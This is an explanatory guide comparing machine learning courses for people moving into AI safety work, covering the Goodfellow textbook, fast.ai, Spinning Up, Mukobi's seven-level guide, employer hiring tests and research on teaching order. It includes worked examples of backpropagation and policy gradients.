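# Which machine learning course to take first when moving into AI safety

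## What a newcomer has to learn, and the textbook of 2016

Technical AI safety is research on making AI systems act as people intend and detecting when they don't. Most of it consists of experiments on machine learning systems, which are programs that learn a task from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Switchers, people who enter the field from another occupation or field of study, therefore usually start with a machine learning course.

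A programmer moving into AI safety will soon come across five suggestions: the textbook *Deep Learning* by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville (2016); Practical Deep Learning for Coders, a free course from fast.ai; Spinning Up in Deep RL, a tutorial from the AI company OpenAI; a 2022 guide by Gabriel Mukobi; and Andrej Karpathy's lectures, Neural Networks: Zero to Hero. The advice that comes with them conflicts, sometimes within one organisation. The career advice organisation 80,000 Hours published a 2018 interview, *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), in which Leike, then a safety researcher at DeepMind, told students to pick a mathematics course over an applied one. The organisation's current guide, *AI safety technical research*, rates mathematics as much less important than programming and basic practical machine learning.

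Part of the disagreement is about the order in which to teach the same ideas. Bottom-up teaching starts with the mathematics or the smallest components and builds towards a complete model, while top-down teaching starts with a complete working model and explains its parts and theory afterwards.

### The ideas behind every course

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. The simplest kind takes a list of numbers x (such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph), multiplies it by a table of parameters W, adds another list of parameters b, and applies a simple non-linear function σ to each result, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. These steps make up one layer, written h = σ(Wx + b). The output of each layer becomes the input to the next, and "deep" learning means learning with many layers.

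Training sets the parameters. A loss function L measures how wrong the network's outputs are on examples with known answers. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. Each step computes the gradient, which lists how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases, and moves the parameters in the opposite direction: θ ← θ − η∇L(θ). θ is all the parameters together, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step.

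Backpropagation finds the slopes by applying the chain rule of calculus, working backwards from the loss. Drori's *The Science of Deep Learning* describes it as the most common way to optimise deep networks. An example with two parameters shows how it works. Let h = w₁x, let the output be w₂h, and let the loss be the squared difference between the output and the right answer. With x = 2, w₁ = 0.5, w₂ = 3 and a right answer of 1, h is 1, the output is 3 and the loss is 4. The slope of the loss with respect to the output is 2 × (3 − 1) = 4. The slope for w₂ is this slope times h, or 4 × 1 = 4. The slope for w₁ is the same slope times w₂ and x, or 4 × 3 × 2 = 24. One step with a learning rate of 0.01 changes w₂ to 2.96 and w₁ to 0.26, and the loss falls from 4 to about 0.29. Both calculations reuse the slope with respect to the output, and this sharing keeps the method practical for networks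 with billions of parameters.

Current language models use the transformer, a network design published in 2017. It handles text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each one as a list of numbers. Its central operation, attention, computes three more lists from each token: a query, a key and a value. It compares a token's query with the keys of that token and the ones before it, turns the matches into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the corresponding values. In matrix form this is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where d is the length of a key and the softmax function produces the weights. Ordinary layers then process the result, and the whole block repeats many times. Finally, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the token that actually came next.

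Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system without known answers. The system acts, receives a number called the reward, and changes to get more of it. The reward can come from a network. Leike explained to Wiblin and Harris how his team had taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. People compared pairs of short video clips, a second network learned to predict their preferences, and its predictions served as the reward. Developers now use the same idea on language models and call it reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

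### What employers have said they test

The value of a course depends on what it lets a person do afterwards. *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* (Rogers-Smith, 2022) collects statements from 2021 and 2022 in which three employers roughly described the skills they wanted.

Research engineers at DeepMind build and run a research team's experiments, often without a doctorate. An applicant for this role who could reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours, and who shared the team's interests, would probably get an interview. Reproducing a paper, also called replication, means writing one's own code for the published method and checking that it gives the published results. At ten hours a week, 300 hours of evening work would take about seven months.

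Andy Jones, an engineer at the AI company Anthropic, asked instead in 2021 whether a candidate could, given a few weeks, add a feature to a major machine learning library or fix a serious bug in one. That mainly tests software engineering. Rogers-Smith quotes another, similar remark from Anthropic: "ML is the easy bit, we can teach that." A staff member at Redwood Research, a safety research organisation in Berkeley, gave the most specific standard. People who could write a transformer in PyTorch, the Python library used for most current research code, should "probably already be speaking to Redwood".

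All of these tests require working code. Redwood's is by far the quickest to prepare for, because a plain transformer takes a few hundred lines. The tests were informal, and none came with figures on how many people who met the bar got the job. Rogers-Smith cautions that Jones's version describes someone Anthropic would hire at once and expect to contribute in the first week, and is little help in identifying who could become such a person.

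The tests are now four or five years old. 80,000 Hours still repeats DeepMind's and Anthropic's, but employers' more recent job notices emphasize work history. Google DeepMind's July notice, *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026), requires a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience, three years in software development, machine learning engineering or machine learning research, and some experience working with research teams. Experience training large models, for example with RLHF, is an advantage. Redwood Research now asks technical applicants for experience with machine learning and software engineering. One engineering task in its undated notice, *Member of Technical Staff*, is orchestrating large numbers of software containers so that many AI agents can run in parallel. According to Wiblin's interview with Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, the difficulty of building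 safety features into the company's Gemini models also increases demand for software engineering relative to machine learning research.

An evening course can't supply three years of experience, so a fellowship is the more realistic way in for a switcher without it. Fellowships also have fewer formal requirements. Anthropic's four-month research programme doesn't require a doctorate, earlier machine learning experience or publications for its January 2027 cohort. More than 200 people have taken part since early 2025, and over 35% of past fellows went on to full-time safety work at the company. MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with established safety researchers, also welcomes technical researchers without machine learning experience if they can show strong reasoning and research potential, according to *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship*.

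MATS is still very selective, taking about 4 to 7% of applicants. For the cohort that starts in January 2027, it set a 20-minute test of numerical, probabilistic and spatial reasoning, which it says needs no special preparation. Applicants to the empirical track who got further faced assessments of research taste and technical implementation, including a coding assessment of three to five hours. The fellowship also doesn't replace a first course, so applicants have to learn the basics beforehand. *Applying to MATS*, an announcement for an earlier 2026 round, says that people who mainly want a structured curriculum with clear assignments may want to reconsider. MATS suggests improving one's engineering, publishing the results and joining a boot camp such as ARENA, a training programme and free curriculum of coding exercises for technical AI safety work.

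### The textbook route

Goodfellow announced in April 2016 that *Deep Learning* was complete after two and a half years of work. KDnuggets' *New Deep Learning Book Finished, Finalized Online Version Available* (2016) predicted that it would become the standard book on the subject, and for years it was. The full text is still free to read online.

The 2016 textbook starts from the foundations and has three parts. Chapters 2 to 5 cover linear algebra, probability and information theory, numerical computation and the basics of machine learning. Chapters 6 to 12 cover the standard deep networks of the time (plain stacked layers, convolutional networks for images and recurrent networks for sequences). They also cover optimisation, practical method, applications and regularisation, which means ways to keep a network from merely memorising its training examples. Chapters 13 to 20 survey what were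 then research topics, including autoencoders, Monte Carlo methods and deep generative models.

Goodfellow and colleagues wrote for university students and for software engineers who want to use deep learning in their products. Readers should be able to program and know introductory calculus. The book covers the rest of the mathematics quickly. It defines scalars and vectors on page 29 and reaches principal components analysis on page 45, with eigendecomposition and the singular value decomposition in between. Those sixteen pages will refresh the memory of someone who once took linear algebra, but they will hardly teach it to someone who did not.

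The book is weakest on practice. Its chapters contain no exercises or runnable code. Goodfellow and colleagues publish reader-contributed exercises on the book's website, and they link to other people's programming tutorials.

The larger gap is that the book was completed about fourteen months before the transformer appeared. Its chapter on sequences teaches recurrent networks, which process text one token at a time and carry a running summary forward. Transformers have since replaced them in language models. Attention already existed, and the book covers it briefly under machine translation. There is no chapter on reinforcement learning. Someone who worked through all twenty chapters would still need another source before attempting Redwood's test.

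The book reached people entering AI safety almost at once. *AI safety syllabus* (Leike, 2016), which 80,000 Hours published in August 2016, is a reading list for undergraduates planning their degrees and people in other disciplines considering a move into the field. It assigns chapters 1 to 12 of *Deep Learning*, leaving out the research topics, and offers Michael Nielsen's free online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* as a more entry-level choice. The syllabus lists nearly twenty textbooks in all, on subjects from statistics and reinforcement learning to game theory and formal logic. This course of study leads to a doctorate, which Leike called "usually a prerequisite for someone to hire you as a researcher". He also warned that in deep learning "textbooks are likely to become obsolete quickly", and within a year the sequence chapter of *Deep Learning* had begun to go out of date.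 Since April 2024 a notice at the top of the syllabus has directed readers to newer material.

There is still a serious argument for starting with theory. Transformers learn by gradient descent and backpropagation, as earlier networks did, so the first part of the book and much of the second apply to them unchanged, while software libraries and model designs go out of date. Even Rogers-Smith, whose own list starts with a practical course, warns that a beginner can get by on very little linear algebra and calculus for a while, but that the gap will eventually cause problems. Researchers may also be tested on theory. Leike told Wiblin and Harris that DeepMind's interviews usually included a quiz on computer science, mathematics, statistics and machine learning. He also thought that online courses and software frameworks do not teach research skills, and he recommended a doctorate or something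 like it for learning them.

Theoretical safety work needs still more mathematics. According to 80,000 Hours, many theoretical researchers spend much of their time proving theorems or developing new mathematical frameworks. In the 2018 interview, Leike wanted theorists to be exceptionally good at mathematics, but for experimental work he asked only for fundamentals: what an eigenvector is, what the central limit theorem states, and how to solve an integral. *Deep Learning* teaches roughly those fundamentals, so it helps future theorists less than its reputation suggests. They would get further with courses in probability theory or theoretical computer science, the areas in which 80,000 Hours suggests taking a theoretical doctorate.

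The textbook covers mathematics that is useful in an experimental role but gives little practice in experimental work, and experimental roles are more common than theoretical ones. Leike's own doctorate was mainly theoretical, but by 2018 he had concluded that experiments were the more valuable kind of safety research. He now appears on Anthropic's page recommending the fellowship that doesn't require a doctorate. The book also lacks exercises, which is a weakness even by the standards of people who favour study. Leike advised doing plenty of them to understand a topic "instead of just thinking you understand it", and 80,000 Hours considers exercises, more than explanations, the most useful part of a mathematics textbook or course.

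Newer textbooks have fixed most of these faults. *Dive into Deep Learning*, by Zhang, Lipton and colleagues, opens with data manipulation in code, sets exercises throughout and covers transformers. Simon Prince's *Understanding Deep Learning* (2023) also covers transformers, and comes with problems and Python notebooks. But neither has replaced the older book in the advice to switchers. Rogers-Smith's list for beginners, drawn up before Prince's book came out, has no deep learning textbook, and pairs fast.ai or the PyTorch tutorials with a lecture course by Andrew Ng or Yann LeCun. The 80,000 Hours list for beginners includes Nielsen's textbook, which has helpful exercises but is as old as *Deep Learning* and doesn't cover transformers either. Age alone therefore does not explain why *Deep Learning* dropped off these lists. Its difficulty and the shortage of things to do in it probably mattered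 more.

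## The 2018 route: fast.ai, then reinforcement learning with Spinning Up

fast.ai's course starts with the practice that the 2016 textbook lacks. Students train a working network in the first lesson and meet the mathematics when the code calls for it. Jeremy Howard, a former president of the data science competition site Kaggle, and the mathematician Rachel Thomas founded fast.ai in 2016. Two years later their course was a standard first step for programmers who wanted to join a safety team, and deep reinforcement learning was the best-known second step.

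### The top-down course

The first model classifies images. Alfredo Canziani, a computer scientist at New York University, notes in fast.ai's collected *Testimonials* that readers of the accompanying book distinguish cats from dogs with four lines of code and less than a minute of computing. This is possible because of transfer learning, in which the student downloads a network already trained on a large collection of photographs, replaces its last layer with one that has an output for each new category, and runs gradient descent briefly on the new pictures. The fastai library hides nearly all of these steps. According to Howard's *Practical Deep Learning*, by the end of the second lesson students have trained a classifier on data they collected themselves and put it online.

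The course explains how the library works only after that. Students write gradient descent and a complete training loop from scratch. They also make small graphical tools for fitting decision trees, linear classifiers and non-linear models by hand. Howard (2022), in *Practical Deep Learning for Coders 2022*, listed this addition among the main changes in the current edition. The 2018 edition followed the same order. *About this course* told students that they would use deep learning in week 1 and start learning why it works in week 2.

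Howard asks for about a year of coding experience, preferably in Python, and high-school mathematics. Part 1 covers images, text, tables and recommendation systems in nine lessons of around 90 minutes, or about 13 and a half hours of video, not counting exercises. Students can run the code on free online notebooks. They use a ready-made transformer from a library to match similar phrases in patent applications, so Part 1 alone doesn't prepare them to write a transformer, which was Redwood's test.

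Part 2 goes much further. Howard (2023), in *From Deep Learning Foundations to Stable Diffusion*, announced over 30 hours of video in which students build Stable Diffusion, an image generator that starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture remains. Students implement what they need in plain Python before using PyTorch's version. They work up from matrix multiplication and derivatives through backpropagation and optimisers to a small framework of their own, so Part 2 is a bottom-up course. *Part 2 overview* lists self-attention and multi-headed attention among the topics, but not reinforcement learning. Howard expects students to arrive able to write a training loop and compete seriously on Kaggle, which is a lot to ask of someone who has just finished Part 1.

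The founders argue for starting at the top mostly because it motivates students. Children know what a game of baseball looks like before they begin batting practice, and few would keep practising if they didn't. Similarly, a beginner who has seen a network solve a problem they care about has a reason to learn the chain rule and knows where it fits. Thomas, who had a doctorate in mathematics, added that she enjoyed the theorems when she took up deep learning, but they didn't help her build models. Peter Norvig of Google called the book's order, examples before theory, the best for most people, and Christine Payne, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that she always pointed newcomers to fastai. fast.ai chose which endorsements to print, and neither of these concerns safety research.

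fast.ai itself has since moved on. Howard (2024), in *A New Chapter for fast.ai*, announced that it was joining his company Answer.AI. He argued that language models had made AI accessible to people who don't understand model training, much as the iPhone did for the internet and its protocols. The course he now promotes, How To Solve It With Code, teaches people to write software with an AI model a line or two at a time. Its ten lessons, according to *Course Details*, include coding puzzles, faster algorithms in PyTorch and web programming. Students work on Solveit, a platform that charges for usage and includes courses at no extra cost. This might help a switcher whose programming is weak, but it isn't a deep learning course. Howard's reason for the change doesn't apply to most technical safety work either, because researchers who train models or look inside them do need to understand training.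 *Practical Deep Learning* is still free online, in an edition slightly older than ChatGPT.

### Research on teaching order

The experiments closest to fast.ai's question compare students who attempt problems before a teacher explains the concept with students who attempt them after. Sinha and Kapur's 2021 meta-analysis pooled 166 such comparisons from 53 studies. On tests of conceptual understanding and transfer to new problems, students who attempted problems first scored 0.36 standard deviations higher (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.51), enough to move an average student to about the 64th percentile of the instruction-first group. In 51 comparisons of procedural knowledge, the ability to carry out a method, the two groups scored almost the same (a difference of −0.03). Adjusting for publication bias raised the main estimate to 0.87, which is odd because such bias normally makes effects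 look too large.

Kirschner, Sweller and Clark (2006) made the best-known case for explaining first in *Why Minimal Guidance During Instruction Does Not Work*. Working memory holds very little, and a novice who has to search for a solution fills it with the search. Their paper reviews earlier research and has no pooled effect size to compare with 0.36. Kapur has objected that the evidence for explicit instruction often comes from weak comparisons, in which the problem-solving group never gets an explanation.

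Differences in learners' prior knowledge should show which of the two theories is right, but so far they haven't. In *Does Instruction-First or Problem-Solving-First Depend on Learners' Prior Knowledge?*, He, Fiorella and Lemons (2025) gave undergraduates a video and two problems on the forces between molecules, varying which came first. Among 367 introductory biology students, who knew little about the topic, those who began with the problems did better on questions like those they had practised, while among 138 biochemistry students, who knew more, those who began with the video did better. Cognitive load theory, on which Kirschner and colleagues relied, predicts the opposite, that beginners gain most from explanation first. Neither order had an advantage on questions further from the lesson. Younger children seem to need the explanation first when the material is hard. In *Problem-solving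 or Explicit Instruction*, Ashman and colleagues (2020) taught ten-year-olds about energy efficiency, and with complex material those who received instruction first did better on both familiar and new problems.

None of this research tests fast.ai's order directly. In a problem-first lesson, students try to invent a method they haven't been taught, and they usually fail. In fast.ai's first lesson, they instead run a finished solution that Howard has written. This is closer to a worked example, which cognitive load theorists recommend for novices, except that much of the explanation comes weeks later. Most of the studies in the meta-analysis also involved teaching mathematics to schoolchildren and undergraduates over hours or days. In about half, students attempted the problems in groups, and in nearly half, the teacher built the explanation on the students' attempts. An adult watching videos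 alone has neither of these features, both of which were associated with larger benefits.

The procedural result is probably the most relevant for someone moving into AI safety, because employers test whether applicants can write working code. That result gives no reason to prefer either order. The experiments were also too short to test the founders' main claim, that people who see the whole game first are less likely to give up.

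Justin Skycak, who is developing a rival machine learning course, raises an objection that applies better to an adult studying alone. In *Bottom-Up Versus Top-Down Arguments in Machine Learning Education*, he accepts working backwards from a goal as a way to plan one's studies, but not as a way to learn. Someone who starts from backpropagation and looks up each unfamiliar symbol is in effect designing a calculus course without knowing calculus, and can't see what is missing from it. His evidence comes from teaching high-school students, one of whom won a $250,000 science prize with a machine learning project. The objection has less force against fast.ai, where Howard has already put the explanations in order, than against leaving courses early to learn from research papers, which safety engineers recommended in 2018.

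### Olsson's guide and Ziegler's six weeks

Catherine Olsson left a doctorate in computational neuroscience to work at OpenAI and then at Google Brain. In November 2018 she wrote *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* for 80,000 Hours, aimed at people who could already pass a Google software engineering interview. She advised those with no machine learning experience to spend a few hours a week on Part 1 of fast.ai's course or on Google's Machine Learning Crash Course.

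Most of the work came after that. Olsson expected implementing and debugging algorithms to take at least 200 hours, judging by people who had already made the move. She advised picking a subfield, reading a few dozen of its key papers and reimplementing a few of their algorithms. She listed deep reinforcement learning first, then defences against adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to fool a network), verification, and interpretability. She thought well-known algorithms made better practice than new ones, and that safety topics could wait. She also advised readers to email the teams they hoped to join, because a manager could tell them which skills the job didn't require.

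She followed the example of Daniel Ziegler, who had studied computer science at MIT and left a machine learning doctorate at Stanford. In January 2018 he was a strong software engineer with only basic knowledge of machine learning. He asked Dario Amodei, who then led OpenAI's safety team, how to prepare for a job there. On Amodei's advice, he and a housemate spent about six weeks studying deep reinforcement learning full-time.

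They worked from a list of key papers by Josh Achiam of OpenAI and got through 20 to 30 of them. Each paper took about an hour and a half to read and half an hour to discuss, so the reading came to between 40 and 60 hours. They spent more effort on code. In TensorFlow, then the main alternative to PyTorch, they implemented four algorithms:

- DQN, which estimates the future reward of each possible action and usually takes the best one. They also added several of its extensions.
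- A2C and PPO, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly.
- DDPG, which handles continuous actions such as the force applied at a robot's joint.

Each algorithm took 2 to 10 days, with experiments running in parallel. They began with easy tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and moved up to Atari games. When an algorithm partly worked, they looked for the remaining bugs by rereading the code and tracking measurements such as how random the agent's choices were, instead of just trying other settings. Some implementations only ever more or less worked. Only their PPO implementation came close to the performance of OpenAI's published code, and they had to compare small details to get it there, such as how each program rescaled the agent's observations.

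Ziegler got the job as an engineer on OpenAI's safety team and also received an offer from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a safety organisation in Berkeley. In *PhD or programming?* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), he describes his method as depth-first, meaning he went straight to the algorithms and filled in probability, statistics and linear algebra as he needed them. He later wished he had spent a little more time on the concepts and mathematics of machine learning, but thought the preparation had served him well overall.

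His case shows that six weeks can be enough for a strong programmer, but not how often, because Olsson chose him for having succeeded. Ziegler also had advantages that a reading list can't supply. Stanford had admitted him to a doctorate in the subject, the head of the team had told him what to study, and he could work on it full time, sometimes for 12 hours a day. The housemate's attempt is the nearest thing to a second trial, but Olsson's guide doesn't say how it turned out. Both Olsson and Ziegler expected that others could repeat the path, but neither had figures on people who tried it and didn't get hired.

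### Spinning Up and the policy gradient

Reinforcement learning was a natural choice because Ziegler's future team worked on it. The team had taken part in the backflip experiment that Leike described and was still working on learning from human feedback. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley was also looking for engineers to try out alignment ideas on deep reinforcement learning systems. But the field also included other work, such as the research on adversarial examples by Olsson's team, and she warned in the interview that the skills a person needed depended heavily on which group they wanted to join.

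Achiam released Spinning Up in Deep RL through OpenAI in the same month as Olsson's guide. It starts with short theory pages on terminology, the kinds of algorithm and the derivation of the policy gradient, followed by an essay on becoming a researcher, a list of key papers and a few exercises. It also has short, standalone implementations of six algorithms: VPG (the plain policy gradient), TRPO, PPO, DDPG, TD3 and SAC. It doesn't include DQN, so anyone following Ziegler has to write that without a reference implementation from Achiam. OpenAI added PyTorch versions of all but TRPO in January 2020, and the project has had no major update since. It depends on Gym, an old toolkit for simulated tasks that OpenAI no longer maintains, so newcomers will probably have some trouble installing it.

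The policy gradient is the idea most worth taking from Spinning Up. A policy π with parameters θ gives the probability of each action a in each situation s. Training tries to increase J(θ), the average total reward, and the gradient of that average is

∇J(θ) = E[R × Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ)]

R is the total reward from one attempt at the task, the sum runs over the actions in that attempt, and E means the average over many attempts. In practice, a program averages over a limited number of attempts. It needs the value of the reward, but not a description of how the reward depends on the actions.

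A policy with one parameter, θ, and two actions chooses the first action with probability σ(θ) = 1/(1 + e^−θ), so at θ = 0 both actions have a probability of 0.50. If it takes the first action, it receives a reward of 1. The slope of log σ(θ) is 1 − σ(θ), which is 0.5 here. With a step size of 1, θ becomes 0 + 1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, and the probability of the first action rises from 0.50 to 0.62.

The same example shows a weakness in this method. If the second action also earns 1, choosing it first would have moved θ to −0.5 and cut the first action's probability to 0.38, although neither action is better. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline, an estimate of the expected reward, from the reward received. With a baseline of 1, the update is zero whichever action is chosen. A2C trains a network to estimate the baseline. PPO also removes the incentive to raise a successful action's probability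 by more than about 20% of its value before the update, so in the example the incentive would end at a probability of 0.60.

### From robots to language models

By 2022 Rogers-Smith was advising people not to begin by replicating reinforcement learning papers. One good reason is that the code is unusually hard to debug. In ordinary training the examples stay fixed, and a loss that doesn't fall is a fairly clear sign of a mistake. But a reinforcement learning agent produces its own data by acting. A bug, a poor setting and an unlucky run can all produce the same flat score, and a beginner has little experience telling them apart. Olsson had suggested reading Matthew Rahtz's account of reproducing one such paper before deciding whether to enter the field.

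Ziegler said in 2018 that his team was already applying learning from human feedback to natural language. Once experiments focused mainly on language models, someone who had spent six weeks on Atari games still had to learn how a transformer works.

Reinforcement learning has since become important again, now for training language models. According to TWIML AI's *AI Trends 2026* (2026), the researcher Sebastian Raschka considers reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards central to recent progress in mathematics and coding. In this method, a program checks whether the model's answer is correct or its code passes the tests, and the result is the reward.

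Achiam's formula applies directly to language models. The situation s is the text so far, the action a is the next token, and the reward R is given when the answer is complete. GRPO, a method from the Chinese company DeepSeek, simplifies the baseline. The model writes several answers to one question, and their average reward replaces A2C's extra network. If one of four answers is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the average is 0.25. Subtracting the average gives the right answer 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25 (GRPO also rescales these numbers), so the tokens of the right answer become more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely.

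Parts of Spinning Up are therefore useful again. The theory pages, VPG and PPO explain much of what happens when a developer trains a language model on rewards. DDPG, TD3 and SAC are mainly useful for robots and other systems with continuous actions. The tutorial includes no language models, and it doesn't teach how to train a reward model on human comparisons of text or how to keep a model from drifting too far from its original behaviour during training. It also doesn't teach the deep learning it relies on. Achiam expected readers to know the basics and at least one software library before they started. A switcher who can already train a small transformer could read the theory and write PPO in a week or two, and would have little reason to do the rest unless a particular team asked for it.

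## Mukobi's seven levels and the other guides of 2022

Mukobi's guide *Levelling Up in AI Safety Research Engineering* (September 2022) divides the way into a research engineering job into seven levels, each with goals to meet and lists of other people's courses that help with them. fast.ai's course, Spinning Up and one of Karpathy's lectures are all on those lists, so someone who follows the guide still has to choose between them. When it came out, Mukobi was a student supporting others through the group Stanford AI Alignment. He took the idea of levels from role-playing games.

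### The goals and the courses

| Level | Main goals |
|---|---|
| 1. Safety arguments | Finish an introductory reading group, write a reflection and decide how convincing the arguments for AI risk are |
| 2. Software engineering | Solve basic programming problems in Python; use Git, the command line and unit tests |
| 3. Machine learning | Learn the underlying mathematics; train and evaluate a simple network on a standard task, such as recognising handwritten digits |
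| 4. Deep learning | Write backpropagation and gradient descent from scratch; finish one to three projects of 10 to 20 hours each |
| 5. Transformers | Write a model such as GPT-2 from scratch and check it against the original |
| 6. Paper replication | Reimplement the key contribution of at least five papers and evaluate their key results |
| 7. Original experiments | Write down at least five research questions, do some research and share the results |

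The goal for level 5, writing GPT-2 in code, is the easiest to check because OpenAI published the parameters of this early language model. The learner loads them into their own code and gives the same text to it and to OpenAI's version. If both assign the same probabilities to the next token, the learner's code is almost certainly right, while a mistake in the attention step would change the probabilities. The check takes minutes and doesn't depend on luck, unlike debugging a reinforcement learning agent. It doesn't show that the learner can train a model, but level 5 also includes fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new examples. Mukobi believed that Redwood looked for people who could write a transformer, so this level roughly matches Redwood's test.

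Within each category, Mukobi lists the courses roughly in order of quality. fast.ai comes first among seven general deep learning courses in level 4, ahead of Ng's and New York University's, and Nielsen's free textbook comes last. He tells readers to choose one. Spinning Up is first of the six options for reinforcement learning, but learners who choose language or vision instead can skip it. Mukobi gives three options for writing backpropagation from scratch: MiniTorch, in which students rebuild the core of PyTorch; Karpathy's lecture on micrograd, a tiny program that computes gradients; and Autodidax, which covers the core of another library, JAX. He doesn't list Goodfellow's textbook as a course at any level.

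Fast.ai tops its list, but level 3 comes earlier and has its own introductory machine learning courses, headed by MIT's 6.036, along with courses in probability, linear algebra and multivariable calculus. A reader who took the levels in order would spend at least 100 hours on these before the first fast.ai lesson, which defeats the purpose of a top-down course. Mukobi does allow for some skipping. He included the mathematics for completeness and thinks many engineers need only the first few sections of each course. A programmer could reasonably start with fast.ai, meet the practical goal of level 3 along the way, and return to the mathematics when something doesn't make sense.

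When they do return, they will need more than 3Blue1Brown's videos, the guide's only suggestion for basic calculus. A machine learning engineer commented that videos probably wouldn't be enough and recommended Khan Academy's exercises. The engineer also suggested some discrete mathematics, because sets and logic make research papers easier to read.

Mukobi's ranking of courses has a weaker basis than it appears to, because he was not yet a research engineer and had not done everything on his lists, "just seen them recommended". A first place therefore means that a course was well regarded by the people and guides he consulted. Level 6 has better support, because he talked to researchers or engineers at seven organisations, including Anthropic, DeepMind and Redwood, and all of them said that implementing a recent paper efficiently was both a sign of a strong candidate and good practice for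 the job.

### How long the levels take

Mukobi very roughly estimates that each level takes at least 100 to 200 hours. At that rate, all seven levels take at least 700 to 1,400 hours, or about 16 to 32 months at 10 hours a week. He expects learners to spend about half of that time reading and watching and the other half building, with more building in the later levels.

A working software engineer can skip level 2. Level 7 can also wait, because Mukobi thinks many people could get research engineering jobs before reaching it. That leaves 500 to 1,000 hours, or about 12 to 23 months of evenings. Someone who already knows the safety arguments and only wants to learn to write a transformer needs levels 3 to 5, which take 300 to 600 hours. That is 7 to 14 months of evenings or 8 to 15 weeks full-time. Ziegler's six weeks come to 240 hours at 40 hours a week, and he started with strong programming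 and some machine learning.

Some readers found these figures too low. One who was completely new to the field had spent two or three times as long on the first two levels and still wasn't comfortable with the material. Mukobi agreed this was fair and added "at least" to his estimate, so the upper figure of 1,400 hours is not a maximum.

The time estimate for level 6 looks especially short. Five papers in 100 to 200 hours leaves 20 to 40 hours for each, while DeepMind was willing to interview people who needed a few hundred hours for one. At 200 hours each, five papers would take 1,000 hours. An earlier version of the guide allowed only 10 to 20 hours per paper. When a reader pointed out the conflict with DeepMind's test, Mukobi replied that he had mostly made the number up and deleted it. He also pointed out that no single number works, because a paper that examines an already trained model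 takes far less time than one that introduces a new training algorithm, and reproducing one important graph takes less time than repeating every experiment. People with only their evenings free may want to choose papers with this in mind.

Mukobi called the division into levels "kind of fake". He advises going back to earlier levels often, and moving on when starting the next topic would be more useful than spending longer on the current one. He also warns that following the guide alone would be extremely difficult, and that capable people could fail for lack of support. He recommends finding a mentor for occasional questions and a few friends to study with every week. The group might, for example, agree to owe each other $20 for any paper they don't read.

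### When to read about safety

The most informative comment came from someone who hires engineers and would move the safety reading from level 1 to level 4 or 5. This person was happy to hire people who were good at machine learning but rusty on the safety arguments, because the arguments were much easier to learn on the job than the coding. Mukobi replied that level 1 had the least firm place in the order. He kept it at the start so newcomers could find out early whether they believed the arguments and whether theoretical or experimental work suited them better. Another commenter suggested calling it level 0 and doing it alongside everything else.

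*How to be an AI safety research engineer*, an undated guide, gives the opposite advice. It tells readers to start by working out which safety issues they care about, because hiring managers won't be interested in a good engineer who doesn't care about any.

These views conflict less if the first reading is short. In *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*, Rogers-Smith suggests starting with two introductory texts, by Richard Ngo and Neel Nanda. He would leave the AGI Safety Fundamentals programme, a reading course on the safety arguments, until after basic deep learning. At about five hours a week for eight weeks, the programme takes about 40 hours, far less than the 100 to 200 that Mukobi allows for level 1. His order is probably better for most people moving into AI safety, because they can find out in a few evenings with the introductions whether the subject interests them,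 before spending hundreds of hours preparing for a job they may not want.

### The other guides

Rogers-Smith also differs from Mukobi in recommending two deep learning courses, fast.ai and a conventional one by Ng or LeCun. But Mukobi's readers have already had a conventional introduction in level 3, so both guides combine practical and conventional teaching, though Mukobi puts the conventional part first. Rogers-Smith thinks people can comfortably start deep learning after a semester of mathematics and continue the mathematics alongside it. For those who already know how networks work, he considers the PyTorch tutorials better than fast.ai.

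His suggestions for the next step are more specific than Mukobi's. The easiest project is a small network that recognises handwritten digits. In language, an easier project is to train a small GPT-2 using someone else's code for the network, and a harder one is to write the transformer oneself or fine-tune a model on human preferences, as Ziegler and colleagues did in 2019. He advises people to send a specific plan to a lab they want to join and ask for comments before spending a couple of hundred hours on replications. He also tells strong software engineers to consider applying immediately for roles that don't involve machine learning, such as building the systems that run very large networks, so they might be better off not taking a course first.

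*Advice on pursuing technical AI safety research*, another guide from 2022, drew on conversations with many alignment researchers. It stresses machine learning programming for future research scientists as well as engineers. Mukobi lists its section on replication, which came from Ngo, among his resources for level 6.

The AGI Safety Fundamentals programme's own careers document opens with an excerpt from Gleave's *Careers in Beneficial AI Research*. The document calls fast.ai the "default option" for a machine learning course and lists Spinning Up among the alternatives. It advises people who have never implemented a neural network to begin with supervised learning (training on examples with known answers) before they replicate reinforcement learning papers. In the excerpt, Gleave says that software engineers can usually learn to turn a research idea into a working model, but that they need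 time to get used to a very different style of development. He expects the transition to be easier for people who have done numerical programming, have an aptitude for applied mathematics and are used to messy code.

Three guides recommended fast.ai in 2022, but not independently. Mukobi described his guide as mostly a distillation of other career guides and conversations. Rogers-Smith wrote that he had copied material directly from several people, including Olsson, whose 2018 guide had already suggested fast.ai. The careers document refers readers to both Olsson and Rogers-Smith. The guides' agreement shows what the community usually recommended, but adds little evidence that fast.ai prepares people better than another course.

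An organiser who had run the AGI Safety Fundamentals programme at the University of Michigan recommended that participants take Justin Johnson's Deep Learning for Computer Vision as their introduction to machine learning, because it was the best electrical engineering or computer science course the organiser had ever taken. This recommendation reflects one student's experience of a course at their own university. Mukobi also puts the course first for computer vision, and he advises students to prefer a good class at their own university to an online one. The case is weaker for a career changer outside university, since a course on images leaves more to learn before working on language models.

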